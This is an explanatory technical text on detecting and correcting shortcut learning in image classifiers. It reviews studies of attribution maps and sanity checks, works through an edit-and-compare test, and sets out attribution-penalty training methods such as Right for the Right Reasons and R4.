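Many image models now learn general-purpose features from unlabelled or captioned pictures before anyone trains a classifier on those features. The model has no class score to explain at that stage, but its features may already contain a shortcut, and every classifier built on them can inherit it. In *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts.

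For models of this kind they explained similarity instead of a class. If the model turns an image $x$ into features $\phi_1(x),\phi_2(x),\dots$, the similarity of two images is $s(x,x')=\sum_m\phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')$. BiLRP, an extension of LRP, first traces each feature back to the pixels of both images, which gives relevance scores $R^m_i(x)$ and $R^m_j(x')$. It then multiplies and adds them:

$$R_{ij}=\sum_m R^m_i(x)\,R^m_j(x').$$

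If the LRP scores for each feature add up to that feature's value, the $R_{ij}$ add up to $s(x,x')$. Each $R_{ij}$ is the contribution of a pair of pixels, one from each image. A person can look at the strongest pairs to see what makes the model treat the two images as similar.

Kauffmann and colleagues applied this to a model trained on medical images and their captions. They tested it on COVID-19 X-rays from mixed sources, much like those DeGrave and colleagues used. The model rated pairs of X-rays as similar partly because both had written annotations. A classifier trained on the model's features did well overall but made many more errors on X-rays from one of the sources.

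Kauffmann and colleagues found a different problem in anomaly detectors, which learn what normal products look like and flag anything unusual. Some of these detectors relied heavily on fine-grained, high-frequency detail. They missed more defects after a seemingly harmless change in preprocessing, a switch to an image-resizing method that smooths such detail away. Like a colour cast, this shortcut isn't confined to one part of the image, so the researchers could see it only after splitting the attribution by spatial frequency as well as by position.

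## Missed shortcuts, false alarms and how to confirm a finding

The successful searches described so far give little idea of how often attribution maps miss a shortcut, or point to one that the model doesn't use. To measure that, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such models for *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They found that the maps could help confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspected, but did not reliably help people find one they hadn't suspected.

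### Testing maps on planted shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues used three image tasks: judging a child's stage of bone development ("bone age") from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. They gave the training images of a single class an artificial feature: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to the hand X-rays of children just before puberty.

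A model may ignore a planted feature, so they checked each model with what they call the spurious score. Let $j$ be the class that had the feature in training. Take images without the feature that the model assigns to some other class, add the feature, and count how often the prediction changes to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(\hat y(x\text{ with the feature added})=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\neq j\big).$$

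A model counted as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three features. The study therefore compares extreme cases. A model that changes its prediction for a third of the images would fall in neither category, and its shortcut may well be harder to spot.

To compare maps, they used the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and anything above 0.75 high. They defined three measures:

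- The measure for known shortcuts takes images with the feature and compares the shortcut model's map with an ideal map, in which only the feature has any attribution. A high value is good.
- The measure for unknown shortcuts takes images without the feature and compares the shortcut model's map with the normal model's. A high value is bad, because someone who never happens to look at a tagged image would see nothing unusual.
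- The false alarm measure takes images with the feature and again compares the two models' maps. A high value is bad here too, because the normal model then seems to use the feature. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

They tested four attribution methods. Two of them are the input gradient and integrated gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values at each layer as it passes the gradient back through the network. These are the results for bone age:

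| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag model and ideal map (known shortcut) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model and ideal map (false alarm, variant) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag model and normal model, tag present (false alarm) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag model and normal model, no tag (unknown shortcut) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
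| Blur model and ideal map (known shortcut) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Maps from models that rely on the tag had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to the ideal tag map (first row), but maps from models that ignore the tag still reached 0.46 to 0.61 (second row). The two were even closer on the dog pictures, where the gradient map of the normal model was slightly more similar to the ideal map (0.76) than that of the model that relied on the tag (0.71). One therefore can't conclude much from a highlighted tag on a single map.

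The fourth row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. But three of the methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is only weak similarity by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the two models' maps did differ on untagged images. The maps of two normal models trained from different random seeds might differ just as much, and without that comparison one can't tell how much of the difference comes from the shortcut. An inspector would also rarely have a normal version of the model to compare it with.

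For blur, the known-shortcut values were 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks, so the maps mostly failed even when the researchers knew what to look for. One appendix table gives much higher values, 0.49 to 0.92, for what seems to be the same comparison in the bone-age blur models. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the exact size of the failure is uncertain.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation besides maps. The first uses concept activation vectors to score a model's sensitivity to concepts that the user names. It detected the tag and the stripes when they were among the tested concepts, but not the blur, and the scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal a shortcut that nobody had tested for. It produced fewer false alarms than the maps. The second ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. For models with a shortcut, the top-ranked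 images came more often from the same class as the test image, which people usually take as a good sign.

### What people concluded from the explanations

Similarity scores can't settle whether a person would notice the problem, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious features and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

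| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None, predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the shortcut model. Among participants who were warned, only those who saw concept scores clearly rejected it, with a median rating of 2. The maps helped somewhat, since people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the shortcut model a point below the normal one, while people who saw only predictions and had no warning gave both a 4. But a 3 on this scale means undecided, and an undecided team under pressure to release a model would probably release it. About half the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, so specialists might do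 better.

An earlier experiment by the same group had a similar result with a much larger shortcut. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on images that showed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The classifier was 97% accurate on pictures of sky or bamboo with no animal, which is strong evidence that it had learned the backgrounds.

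They compared maps from 15 attribution methods with two reference maps. The first gave all the attribution to the background. Thirteen methods had a similarity to it of 0.44 to 0.70, and the other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, were below 0.08. The second weighted the background by the attribution it receives when no animal is present, and all 15 methods had a similarity to it between 0.78 and 0.98. This second comparison is generous, and the highest similarity, 0.98, came from one of the two SmoothGrad variants that were below 0.08 in the first.

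Most of the maps did highlight the background, and most of the 54 participants in the accompanying study answered that the maps for the shortcut model did not highlight what they had expected. They still hesitated to reject the model. Their median ratings on the same five-point scale were 2 with gradients, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients, and some participants recommended the model. They were far more decisive about a model trained on mislabelled images (medians of 1, 2 and 1), but they relied on its visibly wrong predictions, not on the maps. A shortcut model's predictions are mostly right on familiar data, so users don't get that warning when they would most need the maps.

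People may not see a shortcut as a fault. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), a study of how people judge an image model from concept-based explanations, participants seemed indifferent to overfitting and sometimes preferred explanations that pointed to shortcut learning. One possible reason, which the study calls highly speculative, is that people who explain something to each other tend to keep irrelevant details constant, so an unchanging background may come across as a clear explanation.

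### Whether the maps contain the information at all

People may miss a shortcut because the maps contain no trace of it, or because the trace is too subtle to see. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) replaces the human inspector with a classifier to find out which. The classifier receives one explanation at a time and predicts whether it came from a model with a shortcut or from a clean one. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from models that weren't used to train it, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

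The score has a basis in information theory. If half of the explanations come from each kind of model, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, in bits, is

$$1-D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{shortcut}},P_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two kinds of explanation have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. In practice the classifiers were seldom good enough for their loss to estimate this quantity, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. Accuracy has the same meaning for heatmaps, influential training images and concept scores, whereas the similarity measures in the study by Adebayo and colleagues use different units for each.

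The images came from two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, and the planted features were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe and faint noise over the whole image. For each feature, 100 models were trained with the shortcut and 100 without. The classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models in each group, and the other 30 in each group were kept for the final test.

All three kinds of explanation did better than guessing for every feature on both collections. On flat shapes (the dSprites collection), heatmaps from integrated gradients reached 0.80 for the square, 0.83 for the stripe and 0.72 for the noise, while influential training images reached a somewhat higher 0.80 to 0.89. On three-dimensional shapes, the heatmaps reached 0.99 to 1.00, well ahead of the others. Concept scores were the weakest overall, at 0.57 to 0.74. Surprisingly, the heatmaps for three-dimensional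 shapes revealed the shortcut even on images that lacked the planted feature and came from classes that never had it in training, though a person could see nothing suspicious in these heatmaps.

This corrects part of the 2022 finding, but it is little practical help to an inspector. The classifier was trained on 140 models with labels for the exact shortcut in question, and anyone who could train those models would already know what to look for. The scores are better read as an estimate of how much information a future tool might extract. They also come from very simple images.

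Cardozo and colleagues did expose a weakness in the earlier measures. When they tested these measures on artificial maps of pure noise, the maps scored 0.965 for known shortcuts, against 1.000 for perfect maps. The new score separated the two clearly, giving noise 0.51 and perfect maps 0.82. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had measured almost no similarity between random images with the same index. The index's values evidently depend heavily on how researchers prepare the images and maps, so comparing values within one study is safer than comparing them with a fixed threshold.

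### Maps that depend on the image more than on the model

Some attribution methods cause false alarms because they hardly use what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and checked whether the map changed. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A method whose maps stay the same can't help find a shortcut, since the shortcut is something the network learned.

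Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. In the first test, guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM gave almost the same maps even when all the weights were random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no model. This probably explains why guided backpropagation had the best detection value for the tag in the table above and also the highest false alarm values. A tag has sharp edges, so the method highlights it for any model.

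The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input were more confusing. After randomisation, the outline of the bird in a test picture was still visible in their maps, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score remained similar. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, so the picture remains visible in the map whatever the weights are. In their 2020 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues found that several variants of LRP were also insensitive to the upper layers of a network. This doesn't undermine the horse tag finding by Lapuschkin and colleagues, who used LRP but confirmed the result by editing the tag out of a picture.

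A method that fails the randomisation test may still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's result depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, even a random network's map may highlight the object, since there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore combined two items in each image, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to recognise the first item and another to recognise the second. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient then highlighted the item that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

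The most direct recent test is closer to the original horse example. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same data. In the first, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped predict the class. In the second, half of each class had it, and in the third, no image did. The researchers then compared the average attribution inside the watermarked area with the average over the whole image.

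The networks learned different things. The one trained with the informative watermark had an AUC of 0.92 on data similar to its training data but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes, while the network trained on balanced data stayed at about 0.89 on all test sets. The maps barely reflected this difference. For all five attribution methods and all three kinds of training, the watermarked area had about twice the average attribution when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained 2% to 3%.

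Part of the effect came from how computers store colours. The watermark made pixels brighter, and bright pixels normally have high values. When Clark and colleagues inverted the encoding so that bright pixels had low values, integrated gradients and two other methods mostly gave the watermark less attribution, even though the pictures themselves had not changed.

This is a serious challenge to reading a shortcut off a map, but Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score, which removes the signs. In the 2018 sanity checks, the signs were the part of an integrated-gradients map that did respond to the weights, so a signed comparison might have separated the networks better. Clark and colleagues also used only one type of convolutional network and the default settings for each method.

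They also raise a problem that better attribution methods would not solve. A model may predict better by using a feature that carries no information about the label on its own. Suppose that $x_1=y+n$ and $x_2=n$, where $n$ is noise unrelated to the label $y$. The best model is $f(x)=x_1-x_2=y$. It uses $x_2$ to cancel the noise, so a faithful map gives $x_2$ a large score even though $x_2$ alone does not predict $y$. Removing $x_2$ would make the model worse. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. A network might use a watermark this way, to subtract its effect from the image of the fur underneath.

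### Gradients that leak, and shortcuts with no place on the map

Plain gradients passed the 2018 sanity checks, but they can highlight parts of an image that carry no information about its class. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made images out of two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contained a handwritten digit that determined the class, and the other contained the same fixed pattern for every class. An accurate gradient map would highlight only the digit, wherever it was, but the gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks.

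The gradient for one image also highlights places where the informative feature lies in other images of the dataset, an effect that Shah and colleagues call feature leakage. They proved that it occurs in a simplified version of the task for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If the shortcut is a hospital tag that can be in any corner of an X-ray, the gradient map for one patient may therefore highlight a corner that contains no tag. The inspector may then dismiss the map as noise or blame whatever is in that corner.

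To test for the problem in ordinary photographs, they retrained networks on images that kept only the $k$ per cent of pixels with the largest gradients, and again on images that kept only the $k$ per cent with the smallest, and took the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{acc}(\text{top }k)-\text{acc}(\text{bottom }k).$$

If large gradients mark the informative pixels, the difference is positive. It was positive for a small network trained on pictures of house numbers, but across four image collections the gradients of ordinarily trained networks could fail this test badly. Networks given adversarial training, which teaches them to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to their input, passed fairly consistently. On the two-block images, their gradients highlighted only the digit. Most networks that people want to inspect have not had adversarial training.

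Other shortcuts, such as blur, are missing from the map because they have no distinct place in the image. Clark and colleagues tested another of these, lightness, by darkening the whole picture for half of the animals and brightening it for half of the vehicles. A network trained on these pictures had an AUC of 0.97 on similar data and 0.64 once lightness no longer went with the class, a much larger drop than the watermark caused. They split the attribution between lightness, hue and saturation instead of pixels, which might have revealed the shortcut. But for four of the five methods, lightness's share of the attribution mainly followed how bright the test image was, regardless of what the network had learned.

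An attribution map of an image also can't show a shortcut that is absent from that image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a red patch in the training pictures. It then labelled a sheep without a patch as a cow. Grad-CAM could not show the cause because there was no patch to highlight. The researchers found it by identifying the training image that most influenced the prediction and mapping which of its pixels mattered. Those pixels were mostly in the patch.

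If only a few images contain the shortcut, an inspector may never see one of them. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into recognisable segments and lists the average attribution of each segment in a table covering many images. According to the paper, such tables reveal shortcuts in only a small fraction of the data. The approach depends on the segmentation. When Adebayo and colleagues tried automatic segmentation on their planted features in 2022, it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

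### The edit-and-compare test

Since a highlighted feature may be a false alarm, the next step is to change the feature and see whether the predictions change. The spurious score uses the same idea, which doesn't depend on any attribution method. It also works for blur, because blurring a background is as easy as pasting in a tag. The blur models in the 2022 study scored above 0.85 on this test, although their maps showed almost no sign of the blur.

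The test has five steps.

1. Before editing anything, write down the suspected feature and the class that it should favour.
2. Add the feature to images that lack it and that the model assigns to another class. Count how many predictions change to the favoured class.
3. Remove the feature from images that have it and that the model assigns to the favoured class. Count how many predictions change to something else.
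4. If it makes no sense to add or remove the feature, swap it. Every photograph has some background, for example, so the edit has to replace land with water or water with land.
5. Repeat each edit with a control that changes the image about as much, in the same kind of place, but leaves the suspected feature out of it.

The control matters because any unfamiliar edit can disturb a model. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, networks trained without watermarks could not have learned them as a shortcut, yet their AUC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on the test set where most dogs and few cats had a watermark. For a hospital tag, a good control is a tag of the same size and brightness with scrambled letters. For Waterbirds, a land background can be replaced with a different picture of land, which leaves the same cut edges around the bird. For blur, the control can be added noise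 that changes the pixels by the same amount on average.

In a hypothetical example, a pneumonia classifier's attribution maps highlight a metal token that one hospital places on its X-rays, and the team suspects that the token makes the model more likely to predict pneumonia.

| Edit (all counts invented) | Images | Predictions that change with the token edit | Predictions that change with the control edit |
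|---|---|---|---|
| Add to images predicted healthy | 400 | 148 (37%) | 20 (5%) |
| Remove from images predicted pneumonia | 200 | 50 (25%) | 6 (3%) |
| Add to images predicted pneumonia | 150 | 3 (2%) | 6 (4%) |

For the two rows where the team adds something, the control is a blank metal disc of the same size. For the removal, the team paints over an equal area in the opposite corner as the control.

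In the first row, the spurious score is 0.37, and 32 percentage points of that remain after subtracting the control. Each image received both edits, so the uncertainty depends on the images where the two edits had different effects. Suppose that $b=134$ predictions changed only with the token and $c=6$ only with the disc, while 14 changed with both and 246 with neither. With $n=400$,

$$\frac{b-c}{n}=0.32,\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}\approx 0.025,$$

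so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 27 to 37 points. Chance is not a plausible explanation.

The third row checks the direction of the token's effect. If the token merely disrupted the model's predictions, adding it should also turn some pneumonia predictions into healthy ones, but it hardly ever does. Removing the token changes fewer predictions than adding it, probably because many of those patients have visible signs of pneumonia that are enough for the model to predict it without the token. The same redundancy can make occlusion maps misleading, and it is a good reason to run the test in both directions.

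If the blank disc had changed 35% of the predictions instead of 5%, the conclusion would have been that the model is sensitive to any bright object in that corner. A correction aimed only at this hospital's token would not have fixed that.

Counting changed predictions overlooks smaller effects, because a token that slightly raises every image's pneumonia score changes the prediction only for images already close to the boundary. Recording the average change in the pneumonia score as well would capture these effects. With a score of 0.37, the invented classifier would count as neither a shortcut model nor a normal one under the 2022 thresholds. Those thresholds were useful for building clean experiments, but a score below 0.85 is no reason for a hospital to accept a model.

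The test doesn't perfectly distinguish a shortcut from a suppressor, since removing either can change predictions. Measuring accuracy helps distinguish them. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, the networks trained with a balanced watermark were equally accurate whether or not the test images had one, and they needed no correction even though their maps highlighted it. The networks that had learned the watermark as a shortcut lost accuracy when it stopped predicting the class.

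## Penalising attribution to features known to be irrelevant

Once a team has confirmed that a model uses a shortcut, it can retrain the model with a loss that discourages this. The most direct way is to compute the model's attributions during training and penalise any that fall on the shortcut. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, and many later methods keep its structure but change the attribution method or the way irrelevant features are annotated.

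### The loss in Right for the Right Reasons

The method needs an annotation mask $A$, in which $A_{nd}=1$ if input element $d$ of example $n$ should be irrelevant and $A_{nd}=0$ otherwise. Let $\hat y_{nk}$ be the model's probability for class $k$ on example $n$, let $y_{nk}$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and let $\theta_i$ be the model's weights. The loss is

$$L=-\sum_n\sum_k y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

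The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the true class a high probability. The second is the sum of the squared input gradients over all masked elements, so it is small when slight changes to the masked region hardly affect the output. The last term is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

Ross and colleagues considered requiring large gradients on the relevant elements instead, as some other losses do. They rejected this because the gradient on a relevant element should often be small when an example is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. An example without a mask has a row of zeros in $A$ and adds nothing to the second term, so a team can annotate only part of its data.

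The penalty uses log-probabilities because the gradient of a probability nearly vanishes when the model is confident. Take two classes, where the probability of one class is $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $z$ is a raw score. The gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)\,\partial z/\partial x$. At $p=0.99$ the factor in front is 0.0099, so a confident prediction could depend entirely on a hospital tag and incur almost no penalty. The sum of the two log-probabilities behaves differently:

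$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[\log p+\log(1-p)\big]=(1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}.$$

At $p=0.99$ this factor is $-0.98$. It is zero at $p=0.5$, so the penalty vanishes when the model is undecided, but the model doesn't stay undecided about most training images for long. Ross and colleagues chose log-probabilities because they worked best in practice. Using only the predicted class gave comparable but slightly less stable results.

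Accuracy on held-out data, the usual basis for choosing a penalty's strength, doesn't work here because the held-out data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing the penalty's weight, $\lambda_1$, until the cross-entropy and the gradient penalty are roughly equal in size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger value the cross-entropy became negligible and the model did no better than guessing. They used $\lambda_1=1000$ in most experiments. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, also aimed for terms of similar size but used 0.001 on simple drawings, so a value from one project can't be assumed to suit another.

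The penalty also makes training require more computation and memory. Because the loss contains a derivative with respect to the input, differentiating it again to update the weights requires second derivatives. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, note that every part of the network must therefore be twice differentiable, and that even the simplest gradient penalty more than doubles the memory needed for a given batch.

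### Decoy MNIST and other tests

The standard test is Decoy MNIST, which Ross and colleagues made from the MNIST handwritten digits. They put a 4-by-4-pixel grey square in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade is $255-25y$, where $y$ is the digit, so every 3 has a square of shade 180. In the test images, the shade is random.

A small network with two hidden layers had 96% test accuracy on the original digits. The same network trained on the decoy version reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When the researchers masked the squares and added the gradient penalty, test accuracy returned to its level on the original digits.

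Two other groups have reproduced this result. Rieger and colleagues measured 60.1% accuracy without the penalty and 99.0% with it, averaged over thirty runs. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reports 78.9% and 98.8%. On a second decoy dataset, it reports 58.3% without the penalty and 89.4% with it, compared with 89.1% for a network trained without decoys. The accuracy lost to the decoy varies a good deal between set-ups, but all three groups could restore it. Decoy MNIST is an easy case, though, because the square never overlaps the digit and the mask is exact.

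Ross and colleagues also tried tabular data instead of images. They joined measurements of flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. The network was 92% accurate on average, but only 81% accurate when they removed the four flower measurements from the test data. When they penalised attribution to those measurements during training, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the test data included them.

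A third experiment measured how many annotated images the method needs. In images of 5 by 5 pixels, two rules separated the classes equally well: the four corners had the same colour, or three pixels in the top row all had different colours. The network learned the corner rule every time. Penalising attribution to the corners made it switch to the other rule, but this took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data. Only 50 were needed when every training batch included annotated images.

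The 20 Newsgroups experiment tested whether input gradients are a reasonable attribution to train on. The network distinguished posts in an atheism forum from posts in a Christianity forum with 94% accuracy. On an example post, gradients highlighted the same words as LIME with similar weights. They took about 0.0005 seconds per explanation compared with 2.6 seconds for LIME, which matters when training needs new attributions for every batch. Some of the highlighted words looked like shortcuts. The network treated the number "13" as evidence for Christianity and "edu", which came from the writers' email addresses, as evidence for atheism.

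### Looking for alternative models without a mask

If nobody knows what to mask, the same loss can produce several models that rely on different features, for an expert to compare. Ross and colleagues call this procedure find-another-explanation:

1. Train a model with an empty mask.
2. Compute its input gradients on the training set. Mask every element whose gradient is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one. They often used $c=0.67$, which masked 2% to 5% of the elements.
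3. Train a new model with this mask.
4. Add the new model's largest gradients to the mask and repeat. Stop when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change.

On the images with two colour rules, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third model, with both rules masked, did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition restored the original accuracy, although by the last repetition some explanations had begun to highlight the grey squares again. On the combined flower and tumour data, later models had lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy than the first.

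On 20 Newsgroups the results were less clear. The most important words changed from one model to the next and training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable. The procedure doesn't identify which model is right, so an expert has to look at the explanations and choose. If the first model already relies on the real feature, the second may well be worse, and testing on held-out data with the same shortcut won't reveal this.

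### The penalty in the two-feature example

The linear model from the worked example shows what the penalty costs and what it achieves. Its score is $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is the real feature and $x_2$ the shortcut. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $w_2$ at every point, so masking the shortcut adds $\lambda w_2^2$ to the squared error. The weights must now satisfy

$$2w_1+w_2=1,\qquad w_1+(1.25+\lambda)\,w_2=1,$$

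and the solution is

$$w_2=\frac{0.5}{0.75+\lambda},\qquad w_1=\frac{1-w_2}{2}.$$

When the shortcut reverses, the mean score for examples with $y=+1$ is $w_1-w_2$. It is positive only if $w_2<1/3$, which requires $\lambda>0.75$.

| $\lambda$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Squared error, original data | Mean score, shortcut reversed | Correct sign, original data | Correct sign, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
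| 0 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 | −0.50 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0 | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 0.477 | 0.047 | 0.455 | +0.43 | 86.4% | 81.6% |
| 100 | 0.498 | 0.005 | 0.495 | +0.49 | 84.4% | 83.9% |

Each increase in $\lambda$ raises the error on the original data and shrinks the weight on the shortcut, though the weight never reaches zero. Most of the benefit comes at smaller values of $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ from 10 to 100 improves performance on the reversed data by about two points but worsens it on the original data by two.

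The rule of equal sizes isn't quite enough here. At the unpenalised weights the squared error is 0.167 and $w_2^2$ is 0.444, so the two terms match at $\lambda=0.375$, where the mean score after the reversal is still negative. Multiplying $\lambda$ by ten raises the mean to $+0.33$. The rule is better used to pick a starting value, and a shifted test set is still needed to check whether the chosen value works.

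The example also explains why $\lambda$ varies so much between projects. If someone records the shortcut in units that make its values ten times larger, the same model needs a $w_2$ ten times smaller. The penalty then shrinks by a factor of 100, so $\lambda$ must be 100 times larger to have the same effect.

Tao and Shokri argue that the conflict between the two terms can ruin training, because their gradients may cancel and leave the network in a poor state. In the linear model the gradients cancel at the best weights, so cancelling isn't a fault in itself, but a deep network may have many other points where they cancel. Tao and Shokri trained 30 networks in each setting on small sets of drawings and bird photographs, and the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues rarely did better than labels alone. For example, networks trained with the penalty on 50 triangles to tell whether a triangle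 points up or down classified similar pentagons with 59.6% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for networks trained on labels only.

Most of these comparisons had no planted shortcut for the penalty to remove. Tao and Shokri were also proposing a rival method, which trains the network to rely on the informative part of the image. But the results support their other objection, that discouraging wrong reasons doesn't necessarily lead a network to the right one.

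### How a model can satisfy the penalty and keep the shortcut

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so it can lower the penalty only by giving up the shortcut. A network can do something else. Suppose that a tag is either present or absent, with $x_2=1$ or $x_2=-1$, and always agrees with the label in the training data. Consider

$$f(x)=\tanh(20\,x_2),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}=\frac{20}{\cosh^2(20\,x_2)} .$$

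The gradient is less than $10^{-15}$ at both values of $x_2$, so the penalty is practically zero. But the output is $-1$ without the tag and $+1$ with it. The prediction depends entirely on the shortcut, even though both the penalty and the prediction error are as low as they can be.

The trick works because no training example lies on the steep part of the curve, near $x_2=0$. In the original two-feature example, noise in the shortcut puts some examples there. The average squared gradient of this function would then be about 2.9, compared with 0.44 for the unpenalised linear model, so the penalty would strongly discourage it. The danger is greatest for shortcuts that are either clearly present or clearly absent, as many tags and watermarks are.

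Weight decay helps somewhat, because such a steep curve needs a large weight. It also shrinks the weights that carry the real feature.

### R4: penalising the largest gradient nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this weakness with R4, short for "robustly right for the right reasons". Their penalty looks for the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each training example instead of checking the example alone:

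$$L_{\text{R4}}=\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|_2 .$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction loss, $m$ is a mask that equals 1 for irrelevant elements, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The perturbation $\xi$ has size at most $\epsilon$ and changes only the irrelevant elements.

For the tanh model at $x_2=1$, a neighbourhood with $\epsilon=1.1$ includes $x_2=0$, where the gradient is 20, so the penalty is large. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the search stops at $x_2=0.5$, and the largest gradient it finds is below 0.000001. The neighbourhood must therefore reach far enough from one state of the shortcut towards the other.

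If the masked gradient is at most $\delta$ throughout the neighbourhood, changing the masked elements within it can change the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$. A penalty at single points can't guarantee this. Ghitu and colleagues state a looser bound, $\delta\epsilon(1+\epsilon/2)$, which they derive by claiming that a bounded gradient implies bounded second derivatives. That claim is not true in general, since a function with very fine ripples can have a small gradient and very large second derivatives, but the $\delta\epsilon$ bound doesn't depend on it.

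Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a realistic network, so they offer three approximations:

- Rand-R4 samples random changes to the masked region and keeps the worst. It is easy to run but will usually miss the true maximum.
- Adv-R4 searches for the worst change step by step, following the gradient, as in adversarial training. It also underestimates the maximum.
- Cert-R4 calculates a range for every quantity in the network. If an input lies between $-1$ and $2$ and its weight is $-3$, the product lies between $-6$ and $3$. Carrying such ranges forward through the network and back again gives an upper bound on the gradient's change. The bound is always too high, and it gets worse in large networks.

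As written, the formulas for these approximations measure how much the gradient changes from its value at $x$. For a linear model, this change is zero however large $w_2$ is, so the formulas must also include the ordinary gradient penalty to match the loss above.

The table gives worst-group accuracies from Ghitu and colleagues' experiments. Decoy DERM contains skin images with an added coloured patch, ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, and the plant images show leaves on a background that networks tend to rely on. "Output bound" is an earlier method that limits how much the output can change when the masked pixels change, combined here with the gradient penalty.

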